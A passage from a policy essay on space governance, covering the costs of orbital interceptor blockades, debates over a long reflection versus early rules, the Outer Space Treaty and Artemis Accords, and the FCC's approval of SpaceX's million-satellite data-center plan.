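Stone and colleagues use existing hardware and launch costs to estimate that such a system would take $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The 20-year cost is about four times the setup cost, as it would be if the satellites needed replacing every five years. The United States could afford the resulting $30–80 billion a year. It is already pursuing something similar for missile defense, called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

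The idea is much older than Golden Dome. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, traces it to a 1961 Air Force program and then to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for orbiting interceptors that grew out of the Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative. Golden Dome is more or less the same plan 35 years later. According to FPRI, the old debates centered on how many satellites the system needed and how many launches it would take to put them in orbit. Both requirements were extremely demanding for the time.

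A rough calculation shows why the numbers get so large. Interceptors cannot hover over a launch site, because each one circles the whole Earth. Suppose an interceptor flies at 4 kilometers per second and has 300 seconds to reach a rocket on its way to orbit. It can cover 1,200 kilometers. If interceptors are spread evenly around the globe, the number needed to keep one within reach of a given site, on average, is the area of the Earth's surface divided by the area of a circle with that radius:

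4 × 6,371² ÷ 1,200² ≈ 113

The leader can reduce this number by choosing orbits that spend more time over known launch sites. That is presumably why the study's costs apply to a system sized against today's fixed sites. A rival could respond by launching from ships at latitudes where coverage is thin.

A rival that launches rockets one at a time loses each to a single interceptor, while the rest of the constellation stays ready. Launching many at once from one region works much better, because each extra rocket requires the leader to keep about 113 more interceptors in orbit. The leader therefore spends more than the rival unless an interceptor costs less than a hundredth as much as a rocket. A payload that gets through is still vulnerable in orbit, but the rival may not need many successes if a payload can carry the seed of a self-replicating industry to the asteroids.

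A rival could also attack the satellites. To open a gap for a few minutes, it would only have to disable the interceptors within reach at launch, perhaps ten out of more than a thousand. Interceptors could shoot at missiles sent up to destroy them, but they couldn't defend themselves this way against jamming, hacking or ground-based lasers. China already has some of the means for such an attack. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) reports that China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and in a system for bombarding targets from orbit that could get past space-based defenses. FPRI also thinks that cheaper launches have made such defenses more feasible than ever, and that American space companies have no true competitor.

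Critics of Golden Dome think it cannot do its main job. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* says the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades without showing that any system can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. It also argues that the United States will not be able to defeat a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues, however, that better technology makes a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s.

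Only part of this criticism applies to hard lock-out. Large space rockets burn for longer than missiles, mostly leave from known sites and do not release dozens of decoys. A single warhead that gets through a missile shield may destroy a city, but a single rocket that gets through a blockade matters very little unless it carries a seed factory. However, a blockade has to work every day for years, while a shield might have to work only once.

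The critics' case matters more for what happens next, because a blockade that cannot stop missiles leaves the leader open to retaliation. China has 460 intercontinental missiles, according to a count that the Atlantic Council cites. If an interceptor had only 150 seconds to reach a missile, it could travel 600 kilometers, and by the calculation above, about 450 interceptors would have to be in orbit for each missile. Stopping all 460 missiles if they were launched at once from one region would take more than 200,000 interceptors. A constellation built to block a handful of rockets would have far fewer, so a threat of war in response to the blockade would remain credible.

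The leader might also provoke that war unintentionally. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* warns that interceptors designed to hit missiles just after launch would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. It adds that adversaries respond to what a defense might become as well as to what it can do now. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it, according to Forethought's notes for the podcast.

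### Why the study gives a decisive advantage only 5%

To dominate everyone else, a leader must keep blocking rivals' rockets until its own space industry outgrows the rest of the world. An industry that began with 3 billion watts, like the square kilometer of panels in the Mercury model, would need 12 or 13 doublings to match the energy humanity uses today. That would take about a year with monthly doublings, more than eight years at eight months each and about 63 years at five years each. Meanwhile, rivals would be growing on Earth and improving the weapons they could use against the blockade.

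Stone and colleagues call launch the chokepoint for space expansion. It is also a chokepoint for the leader as long as the leader's space industry needs parts from Earth. A rival that could not get any rockets past the interceptors could still attack the leader's launch sites.

The study's introduction, which Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter carries, distinguishes three cases and assigns a probability to each:

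- **Baseline (about 10%).** Space matters strategically, but the balance of power there reflects the one on Earth.
- **Serious (about 85%).** Growth in space compounds into a big lead, and lock-out adds somewhat to it, but a follower with enough resources could still recover.
- **Decisive (about 5%).** Hard lock-out gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

The low figure for the decisive case is plausible. A leader has to be willing to use force, its interceptors have to stay effective through an intelligence explosion, its rivals have to back down or lose, and its industry has to become self-sufficient in time. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6%. But they are not independent, since a leader with much better AI would do better at all of them. If one country had a large lead in AI, the chance might be well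 above 5%, although that country might then win on Earth anyway.

Giving the serious case as much as 85% is harder to justify. The space industry is now about 0.6% of the world economy, and compounding growth depends on self-replicating machines that nobody has built. The estimate makes the most sense as a forecast for a world where an intelligence explosion sets off rapid growth in space.

### Comparing 5% with 30%

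The 5% chance of a decisive advantage is much lower than the 30% that Stone earlier gave the Sun stage, but Stone could consistently believe both because the two numbers measure different things.

The 30% is a share of influence, covering every way events in the solar system could shape what comes later. These include good ones, such as several countries agreeing on how to divide the Sun's energy, and a race to build a Dyson swarm decades after the first factories. The 5% is the probability that hard lock-out lets a single actor dominate everyone else. Forethought mentions other plausible routes to such dominance through space but does not examine them. People can easily confuse the two figures when they talk about a "first-mover advantage". In the RAND report *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain that military planners often claim an advantage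 in moving first without explaining what they mean by a first mover.

The choice of number makes a large difference to the case for acting early. Let the stake be the difference in value between a future in which the solar system stage goes well and one in which it goes badly. Suppose that some early action, such as a treaty on asteroid claims, has a 1% chance of turning the bad outcome into the good one whenever that stage is what settles the matter. The expected gain is then

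weight of the solar system stage × 1% × stake

The action is worth 0.3% of the stake if the weight is Stone's 30%, and 0.05%, a sixth as much, if the weight is 5%. But using 5% alone assumes that a big, recoverable lead has no lasting effect. If such a lead settles some fraction *r* of what a decisive one would settle, the weight becomes 5% + 85% × *r*.

| Assumption | Weight | Expected gain, as a share of the stake |
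|---|---|---|
| Only a decisive advantage matters | 5% | 0.05% |
| A recoverable lead settles a tenth as much | 13.5% | 0.135% |
| A recoverable lead settles 29% as much | about 30% | about 0.3% |
| Stone's earlier guess | 30% | 0.3% |
| A recoverable lead settles half as much | 47.5% | 0.475% |

The two estimates therefore support the same amount of early action if a recoverable lead determines a little under a third as much of the outcome as a decisive lead does. Someone who thinks followers would recover completely should care much less about space rules than Stone's 30% suggests, while someone who expects the first division of asteroids to last, even among rivals who later become equals, should care about them roughly that much or more.

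The comparison with work on Earth also changes. If the Earth stage has the 70% weight that Stone gave it and the stakes are equal, work on space governance must be 2.3 times as effective per dollar to match work on the Earth stage. If space has a weight of 5%, it must be 14 times as effective. That is possible, since few people work on space governance, but demanding. If the study's 5% applied only to futures in which nobody had already won on Earth, and those made up 30% of the total, the weight for space would fall to 1.5%.

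All of these percentages are judgements, because nobody has observed an industrial explosion, let alone enough of them to count how often the leader won. The study's cost estimates use real launch and hardware prices, but we can't infer from them whether a nuclear-armed country would tolerate a blockade. Stone contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent. These guesses differ by a factor of six, which is a reason to look for actions that would be worth taking at either value.

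Even a lead that others can close could rule out delay, because a follower would have to build faster than the leader to catch up, and the resulting race would leave neither much time for reflection. Few countries besides China could join such a race, so most of the world would have no part in it.

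## The case against making commitments now

Governments could try to prevent such a race by agreeing on limits before it starts. Some people oppose this because they want civilization to expand, and they expect limits to weaken whoever obeys them or to become permanent. Others don't object to limits but would leave the decision to later governments advised by far more capable AI.

### Whether restraint rewards the unrestrained

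If one country leaves the asteroids alone for the sake of humanity's long-term future, a less thoughtful country can take them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want early agreements, but they accept that this danger is real. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how newly valuable resources go to whoever is most willing to grab them, while more conscientious actors lower their standards to keep up. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide for people choosing careers, acknowledges that a serious delay might require more agreement between countries than is feasible. Companies want a share of a growing industry, and governments fear that a rival will dominate space.

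This is a good argument against holding back alone. Whether a joint limit would last depends on what each party gives up by obeying it. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, argued that nobody can delay a technology that people have strong selfish or short-term reasons to want. For example, they said, no government could spend thousands of years enforcing a ban on treatments that extend life beyond 120 while people decided whether they wanted an ageless society. But the participant thought people might be able to delay a technology that is very expensive and offers them little personally.

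By this test, limits on industry in the solar system would be hard to keep, because mines and solar collectors could pay their owners within years. A probe to Alpha Centauri could not report its arrival until more than eight years after launch, and one sent to another galaxy would take millions of years to get there. People who want wealth in their own lifetimes lose little by postponing such launches, but those who want their descendants or their ideology to own the stars would lose more and are the most likely to break an agreement.

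People who favor speed also argue that late launchers will find the best places taken. How far this is true depends on the distance. Suppose a rival launches at 99% of the speed of light. Nothing that leaves later can go more than about 1% faster, so it can make up at most about one year for every hundred light-years of the journey. (The table ignores the expansion of the universe.)

| Destination | Distance in light-years | Longest head start a later craft could overcome |
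|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.25 | 16 days |
| A star elsewhere in our galaxy | 1,000 | 10 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 25,000 years |
| A distant galaxy | 1 billion | 10 million years |

A civilization that launched 1,000 years after its rival would lose the nearby stars, but it could still reach Andromeda first by traveling at 99.04% of the speed of light. However, if the rival spent those 1,000 years building industry around nearby stars and launching faster craft, it would probably reach the distant galaxies first too. By Ord's figures, almost nothing would be lost if everyone waited, so the losses from launching late support a commitment to wait that binds everyone as much as they support making no commitment.

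### Whether distance protects freedom

Settlements many light-years apart would be hard for one tyrant to rule, and they could try different ways of living. Andrew Kao, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that settling space would encourage moral progress as well as protect humanity. Travelers might spend thousands of years or more in transit, so he proposes that they could do their long reflection on the way. If they decided that settlement was a mistake, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves.

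Kao's proposal needs a crew that can change its mind, but the first craft to reach other stars would probably be uncrewed probes. Returning home would also take far more fuel than stopping at the destination. Suppose a ship must set out with ten times its final mass to brake at its destination. To return, it would have to brake, accelerate toward home and brake again. Each of these three burns multiplies the starting mass by ten, so the ship would have to set out with 1,000 times its final mass. And a crew that turned back would not stop the ships that carried on.

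It is also unclear whether distance would make people freer, since a galaxy without a single ruler could still contain many local dictatorships. 80,000 Hours points out that settlers might be unable to escape to a friendlier regime, and that distant groups would feel less pressure to follow their neighbors' cooperative norms.

*Viewpoint* (2018), an essay republished by the Genetic Literacy Project that draws on the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, goes further. It predicts that people who spread from Earth to Mars and then to other stars will develop their own cultures, languages and governments, and concludes that the risk of human annihilation could rise rather than fall. Both sides therefore expect settlers to grow different from one another, but they disagree about whether the resulting societies would leave each other alone.

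The answer depends largely on whether a star system is easier to defend than to attack. If it is, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, settlements would be fairly safe from their neighbors, which strengthens the case for dispersal as a way to protect freedom. But a bad regime would be just as safe, and nobody could later correct an unfair division of the stars, so it would matter more who leaves first and with what values. 80,000 Hours reasonably concludes that people who suspect space would go best with no binding rules should be very confident of this before anyone spreads beyond Earth.

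### When the rules become the lock-in

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues against a long reflection. He argues that people's small local choices tend to move in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes so broad that reversing them would be enormously expensive. Preventing such changes for centuries would require a world government much stronger and more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear wars and pandemics. People living under it would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

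The danger of a veto is easy to quantify. Suppose that fifty governments must all agree to end a pause, and that each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all fifty agree is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If the pause instead ends unless all fifty governments vote to renew it, it will almost certainly lapse, even if each government is 90% likely to vote for renewal. A sensible voting rule therefore deals with much of the veto problem. It does less to address Hanson's worry that people would grow to love the pause, because they would then keep renewing it.

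Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to consider especially important actions. A ten-year ban on interstellar probes would fit that description, so someone could accept his whole argument and still support one. His argument counts much more directly against plans that would keep society from changing for centuries.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that a long reflection could permit changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if people will pay enough to reverse it. Fast probes are a counterexample. If someone launched a probe at 99% of the speed of light and regretted it a year later, a radio recall signal would take another 99 years to catch it. By then the probe could have founded a colony at any star within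 99 light-years, and it might not obey the signal anyway.

Hanson also disagrees with the defenders of reflection about what would make the future good. His book *The Age of Em* describes a society run by computer emulations of human minds. He prefers an unconstrained version of that future to an endless long reflection, and he doubts that rules adopted after a period of reflection would improve on it. When a critic said that such a world would contain little of what people value now, Hanson answered that it would probably contain more of what he values than the present world does. Someone who shares his preferences has much less to fear from unplanned expansion.

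Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, gives an example of the older objection that civilization cannot become secure without making some of the decisions it meant to postpone. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, humanity might need a world government, or one dominant power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Enforcing limits in space would raise the same problem, because an agency that could stop every unauthorized launch could also stop every launch by its political opponents. Governments that wanted to keep the option to wait would therefore have to ask who would enforce a limit and who could remove the enforcer. An inspection agreement among several countries would create less of this danger than a single fleet of interceptors, but it would be easier to break.

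### Waiting for better advice

People who would rather defer the whole question can accept everything the defenders of reflection say about human ignorance. *For A Deep Reflection* compares Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable with the AIs of 2023, and predicts that another decade or more of such progress would produce AI that makes decisions very well. It concludes that people should postpone decisions of cosmic significance until then, which seems to imply that they should also postpone writing the rules for space.

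MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere, so they have to explain why space is different. They accept that if AI will soon transform drug discovery, the work of researchers who search for new drugs by hand today will make little difference once it does. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the intelligence explosion.

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenged this in December 2025, in response to a summary of the paper in Bentham's Bulldog's *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* (2025). Bouchard doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, is close. But Bouchard argued that if AGI arrives in ten years and makes progress ten times faster, ten years of work on space governance could be done in the following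 year. The world would then have its rules after 11 years instead of 10, and Bouchard could not see why space governance was too urgent to wait one more year. Bouchard added that if people could not trust AGI to help with this work, they should fix the AGI.

The sum holds only if AI speeds up every part of the work. AI might draft a treaty in seconds, but legislatures would still have to debate it, rivals would have to decide whether to trust one another, and inspectors would have to visit factories. If AI makes a share *s* of ten years' work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the rules will take 10 − 9*s* years. The table compares this with how much the first self-replicating industry would grow in the meantime.

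| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time needed | Growth if industry doubles every 5 years | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 year | 1.15 times | 2.8 times |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 1.5 times | 18 times |
| Half | 5.5 years | 2.1 times | about 300 times |
| None | 10 years | 4 times | about 33,000 times |

Bouchard is right if industry grows slowly or if AI can speed up nearly all of politics. If neither is true, one owner may already be powerful enough to refuse the rules by the time they are made. If industry doubles every month, even a one-year wait for rules is too long.

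MacAskill and Moorhouse expect politics to lag behind technology. They compare this to technology advancing at its usual pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

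The deferral argument also assumes that the people in charge later will want good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that someone could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. A wiser superintelligence built later could not restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control the superintelligence. Fixing AGI, as Bouchard recommends, would not be enough to prevent this, because an AI can work as designed and still obey an owner who is a dictator.

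Less dramatic failures could have the same effect. Officials can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. They might likewise ignore an AI that gave unwelcome advice, or choose one that flattered them. Procurement and privacy rules might also keep the best systems out of government during the months that mattered most. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest removing such obstacles early and setting standards now for how AI advisers should behave. Both measures would make it safer to postpone decisions about space.

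### Christiano's expectation of coordination

Christiano has a more optimistic reason to wait, because he is confident in global coordination. He thinks the time available for it before anyone leaves the solar system is absurdly long, measured by how much thinking AIs could do. By his estimate, a year of delay loses very little, so he sees no need to rush. He also thinks destructive technologies will require strong coordination long before then. If governments manage that, they will presumably have institutions that can deal with launches too.

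Christiano has also suggested a way for people to reflect while a competition continues. Each person or group could have AI systems that gather resources and protect its interests while the people take their time deciding what they want, so a group that thought slowly would not fall behind. This works on Earth as long as the AIs can shield people from manipulation and threats. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that it is harder in space, because the fastest competitors would send out ships at once and some groups might never be able to communicate with each other again.

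In response, Christiano agreed that biological humans deliberate so slowly that much of their deliberation would have to happen late. He had imagined people having ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but admitted that this might be unrealistic. His best guess, which he did not consider especially likely, was that groups would leave over years or decades, after AIs had quickly negotiated agreements that kept slower groups from losing too much.

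Christiano expects people to make agreements before expansion, and disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly about how soon people need to start. He names two situations that might require settling matters early. If attackers have the advantage in space, rivals could destroy much of what they were fighting over. If countries want to divide up space and guarantee everyone's share, they would need to understand a great deal in advance. He thinks it would be more realistic to agree on a process for deciding, which would leave room for surprises, than to divide up space in advance.

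His forecast would be most reliable if several powers still had roughly equal strength when they bargained. A leader whose industry was a thousand times larger than anyone else's would have little reason to bargain at all. His argument also concerns departures from the solar system, so people who share his confidence about other stars can still worry about resources closer to home, such as the asteroids and the Sun's energy. An owner could take most of that energy before the first probe left.

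### Whether present rules would last

Critics of early action also expect the effects of present policy to fade until the distant future looks much the same with or without it. Carson Ezell, who works on space governance, concedes a high probability that specific regulations made before AGI will not matter much. But he expects parts of the framework to survive, and he prefers to develop ways of coordinating that could grow with the space industry. 80,000 Hours likewise calls it "far from certain" that rules made in the next few decades will shape how people govern space in the long run.

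This objection is weaker against a rule that keeps the option to wait open, because that rule only has to last until people make the irreversible decision. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each decade. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 0.003%, but if the decision comes in thirty years, its chance of lasting until then is 73%. If AI packs a century of change into one of those decades, the chance of surviving a full century, about 35%, may be a better guide. A treaty with a 35% chance of surviving would still be useful, though people would have reason to be cautious about relying on it.

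80,000 Hours cites the United States Constitution as an early rule that lasted while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. One successful constitution is weak evidence, since people remember the founding documents that lasted and forget most of the others. A rule can also have permanent effects after it ends. If a twenty-year treaty kept any one country from claiming most of the asteroids, and self-replicating industry spread to several countries in that time, the balance among them might outlast the treaty.

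### Whether the lock-in argument proves too much

Stone replied to Bouchard that the future might be neither a disaster nor a utopia. Several companies or countries might control different AIs with competing goals, or an AI might serve one owner well and everyone else badly. AI might also be good enough at robotics to build self-replicating machines without being wise enough to govern them. In such cases, he argued, AGI could not easily undo the advantages that early space industry had created. Some states and companies would already have access to asteroids, fuel depots, the Moon's poles and launch sites. Governments using AGI would inherit whatever international institutions already existed. Military sensors and interceptors might already be in place.

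The claim about physical access is weaker than it looked in 2025. Stone's later study of lock-out found that occupying scarce orbits and lunar sites would add little to a latecomer's costs. Launch capacity matters more, because a company with nearly all of it could move first once self-replicating machines existed.

Bouchard also doubted that much industry would reach space before AGI. Even at $200 per kilogram, far below today's launch prices, putting an ordinary solar panel into orbit would cost about $4,000, or 10 to 30 times the panel's retail price. SpaceX hopes to reach $10 per kilogram, which would cut the panel's launch cost to about $200, but it has not done so. Stone is right that later AGI would make space governance more urgent, because a large industry could grow first, but the effect would be large only if launch prices fall a long way.

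Bouchard's second reply was that Stone's argument would apply to far more than space. If AGI would lock in control of space, it would presumably also lock in dictatorships, military power, racism, sexism, class differences and the market position of every existing company. Nobody could correct all of these in the decade or so before AGI arrived. Bouchard argued that if AGI would make every present injustice permanent, then AGI is the problem, and people should work on that problem instead of rushing to perfect the world.

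Part of this is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make dictatorships permanent. The danger is therefore not limited to space, and preventing AI-assisted seizures of power on Earth would also protect the future of the solar system. Since money and political attention are limited, such work might well deserve more of both than space law does.

But the argument for acting early does not require every inequality to be permanent. A society that has long been unjust can still reform if the people who want reform have enough power to carry it out. They lose that power if someone else gains overwhelming control of armed force, AI and the resources that support them. Today's wage gaps are terrible for many people but don't by themselves prevent later governments from closing them, whereas an owner of most of the Sun's energy could stop those governments from doing almost anything. So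 the argument implies that advantages are permanent when they let their holder stop any correction, and such advantages are a small part of Bouchard's list.

Prevention may also meet less resistance than redistribution, because most of the solar system has no owner yet. To redistribute existing wealth, governments have to take it from owners who will resist. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries may be unusually willing to set self-interest aside on very distant matters, partly because generosity there lets them look cooperative while giving up little, though it admits that this may not hold in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should control the government, but that agreement will become harder once people can see who is likely to be in that group.

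### When deferral is safe

It is safe to leave a decision to later governments only if they will still have the option to wait. They could correct a badly designed tax on asteroid metal, but they could not recall a fast probe in time to save the nearest stars, and taking back the Sun's energy might require a war they could not win.

This requires more than postponing launches, because wise advice is of little use to later decision-makers who can no longer act on it. They must control the machinery already growing in space, or be able to stop it, and no single owner can be strong enough to ignore them. They also need some freedom to disagree with whoever runs the most capable AI. *How to make the future better* treats preventing autocracy as a key way to keep options open. It recommends stopping democracies from becoming autocratic, making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves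 with AI, and keeping autocracies from dominating the world after AGI.

Let *r* be the chance that later governments still have the option to wait. Suppose that the future goes well 90% of the time if they have it and 30% of the time if they don't. Deferral then gives a good future with probability

*r* × 90% + (1 − *r*) × 30%

If *r* is 50%, the result is 60%. A measure that raised *r* to 60% would improve the odds by six percentage points without requiring anyone today to decide what civilization should do with the stars. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a person can favor deferral and still want some commitments now. Someone as confident as Christiano about coordination would put *r* close to 100% and see little to gain, but a person who expects industry to double every month while governments are still arguing would put it much lower.

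## What space law and licensing already decide

Later governments will inherit today's rules for space industry even if nobody adds to them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what private companies do in space. National laws let some companies own what they mine there, and in November 2026 an American regulator approved plans for a million satellites. Unless something replaces these rules, they will apply when somebody starts to build a Dyson swarm, even though nobody wrote them with one in mind.

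### The Outer Space Treaty

The basic text is the Outer Space Treaty (formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*). Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, count 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I lets all states use space freely "on a basis of equality" and gives them access to every area of every celestial body. It also requires that this use benefit all countries, but it doesn't specify how much anyone must share. Article II bars states from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or "by any other means".

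Under Article VI, a private firm needs authorization and "continuing supervision" from "the appropriate State Party", which is internationally responsible for what the firm does. The treaty does not define which state is the appropriate one, so a company might look for a lenient government. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to each other's interests and to consult before doing anything that could seriously interfere with another state's activities, but they do not need anyone's consent.

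In practice, due regard favors whoever arrives first. Barentine and Venkatesan point out that the first countries to reach the Moon can take the best sites, while later ones must settle for places where they won't disturb existing operations. Their main complaint is that the treaty has no real means of enforcement and no procedure that reliably settles disputes. They are astronomers, not lawyers, but this is easy to check against the text. They still consider the treaty the best option available.

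Some of the treaty's less famous articles would matter in an industrial race. Installations on celestial bodies must be open to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, so a government could ask to see a factory on an asteroid. That article does not cover collectors orbiting the Sun. An amendment binds only the states that accept it. Any party can also leave the treaty a year after giving notice, and in that year an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law and would still bind a state that left, but a state powerful enough to leave might ignore it.

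### Who owns what a company mines

Article II clearly stops a government from annexing the Moon. Whether it stops a company from owning a ton of lunar ice is less clear, because the treaty never mentions extracted material. The US Congress addressed this question in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, for which private American companies had lobbied, according to Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*. Under the act, an American citizen who recovers a resource from an asteroid or elsewhere in space may own, transport, use and sell it, subject to US international obligations. The right begins only when someone has obtained the material, so nobody owns ore still in the ground. Congress set no limit on quantity and declared that the United States was not claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

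Lawyers disagreed about the Act from the start. Gbenga Oduntan, who taught international law at the University of Kent, called it dangerous and potentially illegal. In December 2015, the directors of the International Institute of Space Law, the main professional association in the field, reasoned that the Act was one possible interpretation of the treaty, because the treaty contains no clear ban on taking resources. It was not yet clear whether other states would share that interpretation.

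The Artemis Accords are an American effort to get other states to share its view of resource extraction in space. The United States and seven other countries launched them in 2020 as political commitments rather than a treaty. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" amount to national appropriation, which leaves open the possibility that some extraction does.

The Accords also introduce safety zones. An operator announces an area around its site where others' activities could cause harmful interference, and other signatories agree to notify it and coordinate before entering. A zone should be reasonable in size, respect free access and end when the operation ends. But the Accords set no maximum size or duration, and self-replicating industry might never stop operating.

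Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory of the Artemis Accords in autumn 2026, according to NASA (2026). Portugal had been the 60th that January. As SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) explains, countries can sign without having a space program, so the total is a better measure of diplomatic support than of the ability to mine. Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (May 2026) listed neither Russia nor China. Their absence matters legally as well as politically, because the later conduct of a treaty's parties can settle the meaning of an unclear clause only if it shows that they agree. Even if every signatory of the Accords were also a party to the Outer Space Treaty, they would make up only about two-thirds of the treaty's parties.

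The Moon Agreement of 1979 takes the opposite approach, making the Moon, the other bodies of the solar system and their resources the "common heritage of mankind". Nobody may own resources that are still in place, and when mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international regime to manage it and share the benefits equitably. The countries most likely to mine would have given up freedom in return for terms that nobody had written yet. The L5 Society, a group that wanted people to live in space, campaigned against the agreement in the United States. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed it. It binds fewer than 20 countries today, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn from it. Eleven of its parties, including Australia and the Netherlands, also appear on Tech Times' list of Accords signatories, so they seem unwilling to rely on the agreement alone.

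The United Nations is trying again to reach agreement on space resources. In 2021, a subcommittee of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up a working group on the subject. Under its work plan, the group is supposed to recommend an initial set of principles in 2027, which the General Assembly could then adopt. The principles would not be binding by themselves. The United States, Russia and China are all part of the negotiation, but the group works by consensus, so any of them can block the result.

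### Who grants permission to launch

A company that wants to put something in space needs permits from a national government, and no international body grants launch rights. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, mainly to protect the public. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio and reviews their plans for avoiding debris. The 2015 Act created a right to asteroid material but no license for mining it.

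Radio also needs international coordination, because signals cross borders. A government files its operators' plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and later filers generally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones. For satellites that orbit about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where they stay over the same point on the ground, a filing covers both a position and frequencies. People usually call this combination an orbital slot. Low orbits have no such slots. An operator coordinates its frequencies, then flies its satellites at the altitudes its own regulator has approved.

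Orbital slots can be reserved for countries in advance instead of going to whoever claims them first. Developing countries complained that the good slots would be gone before they could afford satellites, and in 1988 the ITU's members reserved at least one slot for every member country in certain frequency bands. The orbit was already filling up by then, but the satellites already there could stay.

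### A million satellites for AI

The first large test of these permits is under way. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million orbital data centers, which are satellites that run AI chips on solar power, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all the power of its star. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, the combined power of a million would have to double about 52 times to match the Sun's output.

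SpaceX's application drew more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon's satellite company, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse. It says the objections were partly about collisions and failed satellite disposal. In reply, SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) presents the project as a way to meet surging demand for AI computing.

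The FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite plan on November 25, 2026. According to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*, the approval covers only certain radio links for backup and emergencies, since the satellites will normally communicate by laser. SpaceX must also submit a final debris plan and get the license modified before it puts any of these satellites above 600 kilometers, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026).

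SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines. Instead it received a long schedule:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average additions per day since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

(The last column assumes that SpaceX does only the minimum at each stage, and it excludes replacements for failed satellites.) The intervals are the same ones the ITU uses for large constellations. National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026) describes the FCC's previous rules, which gave an operator six years to launch half its satellites or forfeit a bond. The commission voted in July 2026 to replace those rules and drop the bond for most operators.

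Deadlines like these exist to stop companies from hoarding unused frequencies. They also reward growth, because an operator that pauses to reconsider can lose its license. That rule is sensible for communications satellites, but as a default for collecting the Sun's energy, it would penalize the restraint that defenders of a long reflection want.

In granting the approval, the FCC acted like the hypothetical regulator who approves each new asteroid plant because it is safe and useful. FCC officials considered radio interference and debris, but nobody asked them whether humanity should begin the project that SpaceX says it is beginning. Their authority also depends largely on a radio link that the satellites would seldom use. A future operator that relied entirely on lasers could argue that it needed no radio license, though it would still need permission to launch from Earth. Collectors built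 in space from asteroid metal would not need launch permission, and only the general duty of supervision in Article VI would clearly apply to them.

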